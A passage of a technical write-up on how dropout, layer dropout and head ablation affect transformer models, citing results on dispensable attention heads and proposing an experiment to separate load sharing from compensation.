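The researchers also compared dropping whole layers with dropping the attention and MLP parts of each layer independently. Independent dropping did slightly worse, although under the original argument for dropout it should help by making the two parts less dependent on each other. At a drop rate of 0.1, a model with 503 million parameters had a loss on new text of 2.174 with independent dropping, 2.170 with whole-layer dropping, and 2.110 without layer dropout. The paper suggests that attention and MLP work in tandem, but leaves the cause to future work. If they do, some co-adaptation within a layer is useful, and disrupting it makes the model worse.

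### Heads that turned out to be dispensable

Models can also tolerate the loss of heads even if no whole heads were removed during training. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zero-ablated the heads of an existing English-to-French translation model one at a time. Only eight of the encoder's 96 heads made a statistically significant difference to the BLEU score when removed, and in four of those eight cases the score improved.

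They then removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. The translation model still worked about as well for most layers, but doing this to the last layer in which the decoder attends to the English text lowered its BLEU score of 36.05 by 13.56 points. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it caused no significant loss in any layer.

Removing heads throughout the model was harder. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm, but quality fell sharply after that. Many heads could be removed individually but not all together, as one would expect if their functions overlapped or some could compensate for the loss of others.

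Without a matching model trained at a dropout rate of zero, we can't tell from Michel and colleagues' results whether any training would produce this redundancy or whether dropout caused it. Nobody had trained these models to lose heads, but ordinary dropout was standard at the time. The paper that introduced BERT gives a drop rate of 0.1 for all layers. The translation model follows the design of the original large transformer, which also used dropout. Elhoushi and colleagues give the original transformer's rate as 0.1, and Zhou and colleagues started from 0.3 in the feed-forward layers when they trained the large version.

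Some heads may also have been dispensable because they did very little. In speech models, Zhang and colleagues found heads that attended almost entirely to the current position and so mostly passed their input along. When they removed six such heads from the encoder's 48 and retrained the model from scratch, its error rate was no worse. Ablating a head like this has little effect, and neither load sharing nor compensation is involved.

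Michel and colleagues also repeated the removals throughout the training of a smaller translation model. During the first two passes over the data, the damage grew in proportion to the number of heads removed, as if all heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the score. The work had become concentrated in fewer heads, whereas dropout that encouraged heads to share work should have spread it out. If this model had ordinary dropout, as was usual, the dropout affected whole heads too weakly to keep the work from concentrating. Zhou and colleagues started DropHead at a high rate so that it would act before a few heads became dominant.

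### Separating sharing from repair

One could test which kind of robustness dropout produces by ablating the most important heads in a model trained with DropHead and in a normal model, then comparing the damage with the heads' direct effects. If DropHead works through load sharing, its important heads should have smaller direct effects than those in the normal model, and ablating them should do proportionally less damage. If it works through compensation, later parts of the model should restore a larger share of each lost direct effect than they do in the normal model.

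The missing experiment on ordinary dropout would be stronger if it included the same measurement on a model trained with whole heads dropped, since that training imitates the ablation almost exactly. If later heads took over no more often even in that model, there would be little reason to expect ordinary dropout, which removes whole heads far less often, to produce backups.
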